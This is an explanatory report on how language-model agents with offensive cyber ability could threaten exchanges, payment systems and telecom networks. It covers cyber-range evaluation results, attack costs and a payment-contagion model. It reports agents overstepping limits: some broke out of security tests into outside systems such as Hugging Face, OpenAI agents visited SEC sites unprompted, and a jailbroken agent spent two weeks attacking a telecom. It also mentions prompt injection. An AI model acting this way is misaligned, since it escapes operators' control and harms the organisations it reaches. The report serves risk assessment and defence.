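# Risks of language-model agents that can attack financial markets and communication networks

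## What is a language-model agent, and how do markets and communication networks work?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to plan and carry out a task on a computer over many steps. Some agents can now enter, disrupt or alter computer systems without permission, an ability known as offensive cyber capability. Stock exchanges, payment systems and telephone networks run on software. Since the spring of 2026, central banks, regulators and network operators have been working out what would happen if someone used such an agent to attack these systems, or if an agent already operating inside one caused damage by mistake.

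### From language model to agent

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a file or send a payment. It becomes an agent when an ordinary program connects it to a computer. The program scans the model's output for requests in an agreed format, such as a request to run a command or fetch a web page, carries them out, and returns the results to the model as new text. The model then responds with its next request. An agent assigned to find out why a company's website is slow might read the server logs, find a database query that takes eight seconds, rewrite it, and time it again, making a few hundred requests before it reports back.

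An agent's tools are the actions it can take, and its permissions determine what those tools can read or change. An agent with read-only access to a database can report on the contents but cannot change them, whatever command the model writes. Security engineers try to give a program only the permissions its task needs, a principle called least privilege. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job the agent keeps notes in files as its memory and reads them back later. This lets it resume work after hours or days.

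Breaking into computers suits this loop. An attack proceeds in stages, and each stage leaves behind logs, error messages or code that a model can read, as Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues explained in *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. The agent also finds out straight away whether a step worked. Defenders get the same benefit when they use agents to look for intruders. According to Yong (2026) in *When machines attack*, also from the BIS, the newest models, unlike earlier ones, can get through several stages unaided, from finding a serious flaw to exploiting it, so an attacker needs less expertise, time and money.

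### Three ways an agent can come to be inside a system

The owner of a system may simply give the agent access. A broker could allow one to place orders within a budget, and a phone company could allow one to adjust the settings of its equipment. Much of the AI now used in these industries does more modest work. T-Mobile uses it to predict whether an update to network equipment might cause an outage, Sabin reported in *America's telecom giants are holding off AI hackers — for now* (2026). For finance, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), lists fraud detection, compliance, risk management, customer service and operational support. An agent with permitted access can do harm without any hacking skill. It can place a wrong order, or an outsider can mislead it by planting instructions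 in something it reads, which is called prompt injection.

An agent outside a system has no permissions and must find a flaw to get in. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that one such agent broke into a European telecommunications provider, and that its operator gave it a few targets and limits but otherwise typed prompts as short as "Go on".

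The remaining possibility is an agent that has permission to be in the system and could also break into it. Banks have a defensive reason to use such agents, because they want to find the holes in their own software before criminals do. In April 2026 the heads of large US banks said they were working with a test version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic with strong offensive capability. Morgan Stanley's chief executive spoke of using it to look at "different places inside of infrastructure", according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. Permissions are a weaker barrier for an agent that can find a way around them, so a bank that relies on them to contain an ordinary office assistant may need stronger controls for this kind of agent.

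### The path of a share trade

When an investor uses a US broker's app to order 100 shares at no more than $50 each, the order goes first to the broker's computers. They run automatic checks, called pre-trade controls, that can block the order before it reaches the market. These check whether the customer has $5,000, whether the order is unreasonably large, and whether its price is far from that of the last trade. US rules require brokers with direct access to an exchange to run such checks, partly because a faulty program can send thousands of bad orders before anyone notices.

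If the order passes, the broker sends it to an exchange, although many small investors' orders go to wholesale trading firms that fill them directly. The exchange keeps an order book, a list of all current offers to buy and sell, ranked by price and then by arrival time. Suppose somebody is offering 100 shares at $49.98. The exchange's matching engine pairs the two orders within a fraction of a second and publishes the price, and trading programs elsewhere react to it. People do very little of this work. The New York Stock Exchange has now processed more than a trillion messages (such as orders, changes and cancellations) in a single day three times, as Basar reported in *U.S. Exchanges Handle Record Volumes* (2026). A trillion messages spread over a regular session of six and a half hours would average more than 40 million a second.

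At this point neither the shares nor the money have moved, though the app probably shows the purchase as complete. The investor's broker has only a contract with another broker. The clearing house then becomes the seller to the buying broker and the buyer to the selling broker, and guarantees both sides of the trade. For US shares this is the National Securities Clearing Corporation. It also nets the day's trades, which leaves far fewer transfers to make. If a broker's customers bought 1,000 shares of a company and sold 900, the broker takes delivery of 100. Because a broker could fail before it pays, the clearing house collects collateral from all its members.

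The trade settles on the next business day. A central depository updates its electronic record of how many shares each broker holds, and the Federal Reserve's payment system moves the dollars between the brokers' banks. The evidence that the investor has paid $4,998 and owns 100 shares is a set of database entries.

Financial market infrastructure usually means the shared systems that clear, settle and record trades and payments. Nearly everyone uses the same few systems, which saves a great deal of money but also creates systemic risk, the risk that one failure spreads until the financial system can no longer function. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that these systems depend on long chains of purchased and open-source software, so a flaw in one widely used component can appear in many institutions at once.

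Operators keep their most important systems partly separate from the rest. When Microsoft's email service failed around the world in November 2026, the Stock Exchange of Thailand lost incoming email, but trading, settlement, its depository and company announcements continued because email ran separately from them. The exchange's deputy manager for technology gave this account in a report that month on RYT9, a Thai news site.

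### The path of a call or message

A mobile call begins as a radio signal from the phone to a nearby base station. Cables or microwave links carry the signal on to the operator's core, a group of systems in a fairly small number of data centres. Software in the core checks the phone's SIM against a subscriber database, works out where to send the call, sets it up and records it for the bill. Landline calls and home broadband start instead on a copper or fibre line to a cabinet or exchange building.

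If the person being called uses a different operator, the call crosses a link between the two companies' networks. The second operator's core network looks up the area from which that person's phone last reported, the base stations there send out an alert, and the phone rings. The two networks set up and end the call using control messages, called signalling, which travel separately from the callers' voices.

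A message in an app such as WhatsApp takes the same route as far as the core, then enters the internet, which consists of many separately owned networks joined by routers. The routers exchange lists of the addresses they can reach and use those lists to forward each packet of data. The message may cross an undersea cable on its way to the app company's servers, which send it through the friend's operator to the friend's phone.

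An operator configures and monitors its equipment with software called the network management system, which carries none of this traffic. Engineers use it to see alarms, change settings, install updates and restart machines, often thousands from one control room. If the system stopped, most calls would continue for some time. Who controls it matters more than whether it is running, because an engineer, an agent or an intruder can use it to send a wrong setting to a large part of the network within minutes.

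### Three kinds of harm

Security specialists classify harm to a computer system as a loss of confidentiality (someone exposes secrets), integrity (someone alters data) or availability (someone stops the service).

| Harm | Everyday example in finance | Everyday example in communications |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets exposed | A stranger reads a customer's bank statements | A stranger reads the list of numbers a subscriber has called |
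| Data altered | A thief changes the account number stored for a supplier, and the next payment goes to the thief | A thief changes a subscriber's record, and her text messages arrive on another phone |
| Service stopped | A card payment fails at the till because the bank's computers are down | Every phone in a town loses its signal |

A single break-in can cause all of these, but some can also happen without one. In November 2026 a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed online banking at several large US banks, Hanson reported in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (2026). The same week, trouble spread through the network behind US air traffic control and reached 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports. The government stopped departures nationwide. Early findings pointed to two sites that had flooded the system with data, one of which was where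 a contractor had been installing a new router. Officials have not linked either failure to hackers. Central payment systems have also stopped by accident. Adrian and colleagues cite failures of the euro area's TARGET services in February 2025 and the Bank of England's settlement system in 2023.

An outage is obvious, but a theft of secrets may go unnoticed for months because the copied file is still in its place. Altered data can be the worst of the three for a market. The clearing house and the depository keep the record that everyone else trusts, and after a suspected change somebody has to establish which entries are still right while new trades keep arriving. Aldasoro and colleagues warn that disruptions to payment, trading and post-trade systems can be hard to detect and to unwind. False payments are already a problem on a smaller scale. India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, has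 warned that AI-assisted attackers are abusing firms' trusted business procedures to trigger unauthorised payments, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. An exploit is working code or a working procedure that uses the vulnerability. Many vulnerabilities never get an exploit, because building a reliable one has usually taken skill and time. A patch is a software update that removes the vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has had no days to patch.

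A public catalogue gives each known vulnerability a number, and a scoring system rates its severity out of 10. Aldasoro and colleagues counted the critical entries, those scoring nine or more, and found about seven a day in 2018–21, ten a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day in the weeks after 1 April 2026. They interpret the increase cautiously because the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws have also grown.

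Attackers learn of a flaw when it is published, so mobile operators try to install a patch before attackers can use it. They aim to do this within 24 to 72 hours, according to *CEO Briefing* (2026) from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. GSMA expects AI to shrink that window to minutes, and most operators cannot patch that fast. Taking network equipment offline for an update can cut off customers, and manufacturers no longer issue updates for some older equipment. T-Mobile's head of cybersecurity told Sabin that the company now calls teams together over an especially urgent flaw once or twice a month, up from about once a year two years ago.

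Stock exchanges have a similar difficulty. Graham reported in *Equity exchanges prepare for 23/5 trading on Sunday* (2026) that five US exchange operators planned to begin trading 23 hours a day, five days a week, on Sunday 6 December 2026. That schedule would leave one hour a day and the weekend for work that requires systems to be shut down. Many attackers do not need zero-days. Two of the flaws the agent used against the European provider had catalogue numbers from 2013 and 2020.

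Who can run a capable model depends partly on how its developer releases it. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their leading models on computers under their control, so the companies can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers set during training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it. This lets a bank use the model without sending data to an outside company, but it also lets a criminal retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot take the copies back.

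### When officials took up the subject

Regulators had been working on hacking for years, and issued global guidance on cyber resilience for financial market infrastructure in 2016. AI moved to the top of their agenda after 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release. The company said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic shared the model with about 40 companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could start fixing the vulnerabilities.

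Within days the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had called in the heads of large Wall Street banks and the chair of the Federal Reserve. Policymakers had expected to discuss the Middle East, private credit and government debt at the IMF and World Bank spring meetings the following week, but Mythos dominated the talks, according to The Irish Times. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said she did not think a framework for governing such models existed. Some in the industry were reserving judgement. An executive at a large European bank that had not been able to test the model thought it "too early to know".

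The G7 finance ministers promised in May to share information and map the risks. At the end of August, Andrew Bailey raised the matter with the largest economies in his *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026). Bailey is governor of the Bank of England and chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors risks to the global financial system. He called the cyber risk from the most advanced AI the "most immediate concern" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*).

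The telecommunications industry took up the question in the weeks after the announcement, with a grievance of its own. GSMA complained that Anthropic had left network operators and their suppliers out of Project Glasswing, the group with early access to Mythos, so that the big technology companies would repair their systems while telephone networks stayed exposed. (GSMA's list of the group's members does include Cisco, a large maker of network equipment.)

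As of 8 December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of an AI agent disrupting a stock exchange, a clearing house or a national communication network. Some cases may never have become public, and Aldasoro and colleagues note that attackers do not report themselves. The security chiefs of AT&T and Comcast told Sabin that they had seen no rise in successful intrusions, although attempts on Comcast had increased. The closest known cases are the false payments in India and the break-in at the European provider. In the break-in, the agent reported reaching subscribers' billing records, but Mascellino mentions no interruption of service. OpenAI's agents have also unexpectedly visited two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets. According to *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026), the agents read public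 information there, and the company found no sign that they had changed anything.

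## How good are agents at breaking into networks?

Evaluators measure an agent's offensive ability mostly on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attack and defence. They give the agent a goal, such as control of a particular server, let it work for hours or days, and count how often it succeeds. By December 2026 the best agents could take over a small, well-secured company network without human help if nobody was actively defending it. These tests simulate fictional companies, none of which is a financial exchange or a telephone operator.

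### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government's science department, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak path planted for the agent to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI took five months to design, build and secure it, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped to build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

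The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). Administrators work from a dedicated machine, computers sign or encrypt the traffic between them, and automated security software looks for attacks. An agent starts without an account on the network, working from a computer that can reach it. AISI told each agent to gain administrative control of the research section's Windows computers and gave it no other guidance.

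GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the 12th, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

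The models also worked in a way that was new to AISI. They formed hypotheses about how the protected services behaved, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that it had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". In response, the NCSC said in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

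Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a real company. AISI switched off the models' misuse safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. AISI notes in its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that the results therefore do not show what the public could do with the same models. No security team, human or AI, watched for alarms or responded to them. One Windows protection was off because it did not work well on the simulated machines, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.

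AISI also set up the range's router incorrectly, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers, a step that was meant to be part of the challenge. Zero Energy is therefore better evidence about what an agent can do once it has a foothold than about how easily it gets one.

Other limits of the test could have made the models look more or less capable than they would be against a real network. The test network was small and sat entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. In practice, intruders benefit from staff who click on bad links and from forgotten old machines, and the test network had neither. AISI thinks the models might have done better still with more money, a better agent program or some human guidance. It did not test how useful they would be as assistants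 to a human attacker.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

Eight months earlier, no model had finished even an undefended range. AISI had been testing models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network and follows a planted chain of weaknesses. There are no defenders, and setting off an alarm has no consequences.

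Folkerts, Payne and colleagues described the range in *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios* (2026) and compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. They set a budget in tokens, the short chunks of text that models read and write. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the person running the test. The best run reached step 22.

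In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to reach the end, in 3 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 a few weeks later, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. Mythos improved through further work on the same model, so counting product releases is an unreliable way to track progress.

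The May update also included the first success on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which operates physical machinery. Folkerts and colleagues had found that the best models completed fewer than two of its seven steps on average. The newer Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs.

By August, four publicly released closed models had solved The Last Ones, and the best two had succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The range was becoming too easy for comparing the leading models, and AISI had already begun building harder ones. The older ranges and Zero Energy don't share a scale, but the difference between them is large. In April the best model finished a weakly defended network with a planted route less than a third of the time, whereas in November GPT-6.2 Astra finished a hardened one with no planted route every time.

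### What ten or twelve runs can establish

A model's output is partly random, so two runs of the same agent on the same network can end differently. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra would solve Zero Energy 90% of the time over thousands of runs. It would still have a 28% chance of solving it 12 times in a row, because 0.9 multiplied by itself 12 times is 0.28. If its success rate were 74%, that chance would be under 3%.

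A 95% interval conventionally excludes any true success rate at which a result this high, or this low, would occur less than 2.5% of the time. For 12 successes in 12 runs, the interval extends from about 74%, which is the p that solves p¹² = 0.025, to 100%. For 3 successes in 10 runs, it extends from about 7% to 65%.

We therefore can't tell from the April scores of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, 3 and 2 of 10, which was better. Ten failures also don't show that a model is incapable, since a model that succeeds 30% of the time would fail all ten attempts about one time in 35. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it counts partial progress. The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures to 23 successes in 23 attempts is too large to attribute to luck.

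These intervals cover only random variation between runs on the same network. All 23 successes came from one range with one set of weaknesses, including the router error. A hundred more runs there would narrow the intervals but provide little evidence about how agents would perform on a different company's network.

### Shorter tasks and the doubling time

AISI also tests models with a set of 95 shorter, self-contained tasks at four levels of difficulty. Each task tests one skill, such as working out what an unfamiliar program does or exploiting a flaw in a website. At the hardest level, Mythos Preview passed 68.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 71.4%, according to figures that Aldasoro and colleagues collected.

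The institute uses the shorter tasks to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, which multiplies it by about 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which multiplies it by nearly six. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends.

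The estimate rests on fairly limited data. People had timed just over a third of the tasks, and experts guessed the length of the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tests can no longer measure the limit of its abilities. AISI also caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep models comparable, and this cap understates what they can do. But the pre-Mythos estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out. Results from the research non-profit METR on software engineering, a broader skill, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

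Some benchmarks test a single stage of an attack, turning a known vulnerability into a working exploit. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 such tasks based on flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. The model scored 39.0% when OpenAI tested it on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. It scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder test of the same kind.

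The score may have fallen from 100% to 39% because the model had learned about the older flaws in training, or because the newer ones are harder. Both explanations suggest some caution about high scores on published vulnerabilities. But an attacker may not need a high score, because an agent that can exploit four in ten recent flaws can try another when it fails on one.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

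Open-weight models can't be recalled once released, so defenders want to know how long they take to catch up with closed ones. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI estimated the lag by matching open and closed models with similar scores. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as a closed model from February on short tasks and one from the previous November on the ranges.

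The leading closed models made an unusually large jump in April, and it was unclear whether open models would repeat it as quickly. The first evidence, from an open model called Kimi K3 that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July, was mixed. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best US models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so in about half of the tasks.

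Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, closed most of that distance. It came out in October, and Moonshot published the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it performed about as well as Mythos 5, Anthropic's model from June, on three new ranges with stronger defences than The Last Ones. One of them, Doing Life, simulates a small company that follows baseline security guidance, with real-time antivirus on every machine and weaker login methods disabled, according to Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Those counts show that neither model is far ahead, but they are too small to show that the two are equal. Neither model finished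 Zero Energy.

AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, so AISI did not have to modify it. Moonshot had said that it removed hacking material from the model's training data before releasing the weights, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Kimi might have scored higher with that material, but it still matched Mythos 5, whose developer restricts access to it.

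AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". If it holds again, an open-weight model able to solve Zero Energy would arrive between about March and June 2027, four to seven months after GPT-6.2 Astra. These dates are a rough extrapolation from a handful of models, and a developer could decide not to publish the weights of a model that strong.

### The cost of an attack

In July 2026 Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that a full attack by Mythos Preview would cost $5,000 to $10,000, assuming it used about 100 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on Zero Energy, a harder network, had a median cost of $168, which is 30 to 60 times less.

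| Model | What the money pays for | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Attack using 100 million tokens | $5,000–10,000 | Aldasoro and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5, GPT-5.5 | The same | About a fifth as much | Aldasoro and colleagues |
| Cheaper models such as Grok or DeepSeek | The same | From $50–100 | Aldasoro and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Range run using 100 million tokens | About $85 | AISI |
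| GLM-5.2 | The same | About $46 | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The same | $1.19 | AISI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Median success on Zero Energy | $429 | Zorz |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Median success on Zero Energy | $168 | Zorz |

The cost of an attack probably fell by much less than the 30-fold drop in five months that the headline figures imply, although the money spent in December bought a more capable attacker. For the same number of tokens, AISI's own July estimates were already far below those of Aldasoro and colleagues. This is probably because an agent rereads most of its earlier work at every step, and developers charge much less for text that the model has just processed. Aldasoro and colleagues seem to have priced the tokens at closer to the full rate. Mythos Preview was also an unusually expensive model.

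AISI put the cost of each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro at about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). If that figure leaves out failed runs, an attacker who succeeds three times in ten would spend about $140 per success, assuming failures cost as much as successes. A criminal group could easily afford either amount.

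These figures cover only part of the cost of a real operation. An attacker also has to choose a target, hide where the attack comes from and turn access into money or disruption, and some of that still takes people. But model usage is no longer the expensive part. At $168 a run, a group with $10,000 could make about 60 attempts, either all against the same company or each against a different one.

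### How much carries over to exchanges and telephone networks?

AISI's ranges resemble the office networks of exchanges, clearing houses and mobile operators, where staff read email and administrators manage accounts. None of the ranges contains a matching engine, a clearing house's records or a mobile operator's core. The results therefore apply most directly to the early part of an attack. To go further, an agent would have to cross from the office network into the separate core systems and then deal with specialised software about which little is public. The models' experiments on Zero Energy suggest they could learn some of this software during an attack, but failed experiments on a live system cause errors that engineers may notice.

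The biggest difference between these tests and an attack on a large bank may be that the bank has people watching its network day and night. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed more than 15 hours on a network that nobody was watching. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on avoiding detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. It had improved more at breaking in, and scored 100% on simulated network attacks.

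Irregular judged that offensive use of GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This seems to conflict with the model's perfect record on Zero Energy. The two evaluators may define "hardened" differently, and the router error and the missing Windows protection may also explain some of the difference. An exchange's core systems are probably closer to Irregular's hardest targets than to an ordinary company's network, though how close will vary by exchange.

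Agents have also broken into real systems. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached systems outside the test, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. So an agent much less inventive than the ones that solved Zero Energy can still put a company at risk. As of September, though, observers had not seen a rise in attacks comparable to the rise in software patches.

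Cooling Tower is the nearest test for communication networks, because a telephone operator also uses central software to control a large amount of physical equipment. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, which shows that an agent can get from ordinary computers to the systems that run machinery. But the range was undefended, and industrial equipment differs from telephone equipment in its software and safety systems, so the 30% success rate can't be used as an estimate for a phone company.

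The closest tests in finance involve smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that automatically hold and transfer cryptocurrency. A flaw in a contract can let an attacker take it directly. OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm published the EVMbench benchmark in February 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 72.2% at exploiting flawed contracts in the benchmark's simulation, while GPT-5, a model about six months older, scored 31.9%.

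An earlier Anthropic experiment, *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (2025), measured the sums at stake. The $4.6M is what agents stole in simulation from contracts that real attackers had robbed after the models' training data ended. The researchers also ran two models on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Each found two new vulnerabilities, together worth $3,694, and running GPT-5 on the whole set cost $3,476. Searching for unknown flaws therefore barely paid for itself, but those models are now more than a year old.

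Smart contracts are a much more exposed target than a stock exchange. Anyone can read the code of many smart contracts and send them instructions, so an attacker does not have to break into a private network first. Stolen cryptocurrency is also hard to recover, whereas an exchange can cancel trades and a bank can sometimes recall a payment. These tests show that agents can find and exploit errors in financial logic, but not whether they could reach the systems that record ownership of ordinary shares or change those records unnoticed.

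## What could a cyberattack do to financial markets?

Most cyberattacks on a bank or broker cost that firm and its customers money but leave the market working. An attack becomes systemic when it stops firms that weren't attacked from operating. This can happen when a disrupted service has no real substitute, nobody trusts the records, many firms depend on the same supplier, or people lose confidence and withdraw their money.

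### How one firm's failure reaches the others

CHIPS, a private payment system, shows why some services are hard to replace. Large banks use it to settle about $1.7 trillion of payments a day, and they need little cash to do so because CHIPS offsets what they owe one another. If CHIPS stopped, the banks could send the same payments over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, but they would have to pay each one in full. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, estimated that the extra payments would average about three times the banks' reserves, the money they keep in accounts at the central bank. The banks therefore could not afford to move all their CHIPS payments to Fedwire at once.

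A bank with plenty of money may still stop making payments if it can't trust its records. Fedwire payments are final, so a bank that is unsure whom it owes has good reason to hold its payments until it has checked. In 1985 a software failure at Bank of New York damaged the database it used to identify who should receive its payments. *Cyberattacks and Financial Stability* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2022) recounts that the Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open for the bank until 2:15 the next morning and then made it an unusually large loan. The loan gave the bank time to repair the database. If an intruder had quietly altered customers' balances over several months, a loan would not have helped the bank determine which balances were right.

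A shared supplier links firms that may have no dealings with one another. Banks buy much of their core software and computing from outside companies, which can often afford better security than a small bank. But when one of these companies has an outage, all its customers lose service on the same day. A supervisor who has mapped only lending between banks would miss this connection.

The effect on confidence is harder to predict. In an ordinary bank run, customers hurry because those who withdraw first get all their money. A cyberattack may block withdrawals, so that there is no advantage in being first. But customers of other banks, or of undamaged parts of the same bank, can still withdraw, and may do so because they cannot tell what else has been hit.

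### Three banks, one of which cannot send

Suppose a country has three banks, A, B and C, and each starts the day with $10 billion in reserves. On a normal day each bank pays $8 billion to each of the others, so it sends $16 billion, receives $16 billion and ends with the $10 billion it started with.

One morning an attack stops A from sending payments, but A's account at the central bank can still receive them. B sends its usual $16 billion but receives only the $8 billion from C, and finishes the day with $2 billion. The same happens to C.

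| Reserves, $ billion | Start | End of day 1 | End of day 2, if B and C try to pay everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A (cannot send) | 10 | 26 | 42 |
| Bank B | 10 | 2 | −6 |
| Bank C | 10 | 2 | −6 |

The total stays at $30 billion, but A has collected money that it cannot pass on. On the second day B and C each need to borrow $6 billion, although neither has made a loss or suffered a break-in.

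The outcome depends heavily on what B knows. If B and C learn at once that A is the problem, they can stop paying A and keep paying each other, and both finish with $10 billion. A's customers still suffer and do not receive payments. But if B knows only that money is not arriving, it may protect itself by paying nobody. C then receives nothing, and if it makes its own payments it is $6 billion short by the end of the first day, so B's caution brings on the crisis a day earlier.

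### The New York Fed's model

Eisenbach and colleagues did this calculation using Fedwire records from 2018, when banks sent about $2.8 trillion on an average day. They removed all the payments that one large bank sent in a day. They assumed that the attacked bank still received money, that every other bank made the same payments it had actually made that day, and that no authority intervened. They repeated this for every working day of the year and for each of the five most active banks, which together sent nearly half of all payments by value.

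They then counted how many other banks ended the day unusually short of reserves. A bank counted as impaired if its reserves fell below

threshold = average − 2 × standard deviation,

with both figures taken from its own balances over the previous 30 days. (The standard deviation measures how much a balance normally varies.) If bank B in the example usually held $10 billion with a standard deviation of $1 billion, its threshold would be $8 billion, and a balance of $2 billion would be far below it.

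In the working paper, an attack on one of the five banks impaired an average of only 6% of other institutions, but these held about 38% of bank assets, excluding the attacked bank's. The percentages differ so much because the largest banks mostly pay each other. In the version published in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022) give the average share of assets as 31%. The working paper's calculation for longer attacks also starts at a little over 30% on the first day, so "about a third" is probably the safest summary.

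The damage grew the longer the attacked bank made no payments. After five days, impaired banks held almost 60% of assets, and the reserves needed to bring them all back to their thresholds had risen from $122 billion to about $1 trillion. Letting banks stop paying once their own deficit passed its worst level of the year hardly changed the share of impaired banks. But the total value of missed payments, including the attacked bank's own, could then exceed two and a half times daily US economic output.

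An attack on the worst day of the year for a given bank would have about 63% more impact than one on an average day, but identifying that day in advance would take detailed knowledge of many banks' payments. An attacker could see that markets were in trouble without inside knowledge. In *When It Rains, It Pours* (2025), Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee applied the method to 2020 and found that an attack in late February or early March, as the pandemic hit markets, would have had about 50% more impact than during the rest of that year. The vulnerability began to fall in the second week of March, when the Federal Reserve was injecting large amounts of money for reasons unrelated to cyberattacks.

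The headline figure looks more alarming than the event might be. A bank counts as "impaired" when it falls below its threshold, which means it has less cash than usual but may be nowhere near failing. A bank with very steady reserves can cross that threshold after a modest loss of income. The model also does not estimate how likely an attack is, and it leaves out any rescue, even though the central bank's most obvious response would be to lend.

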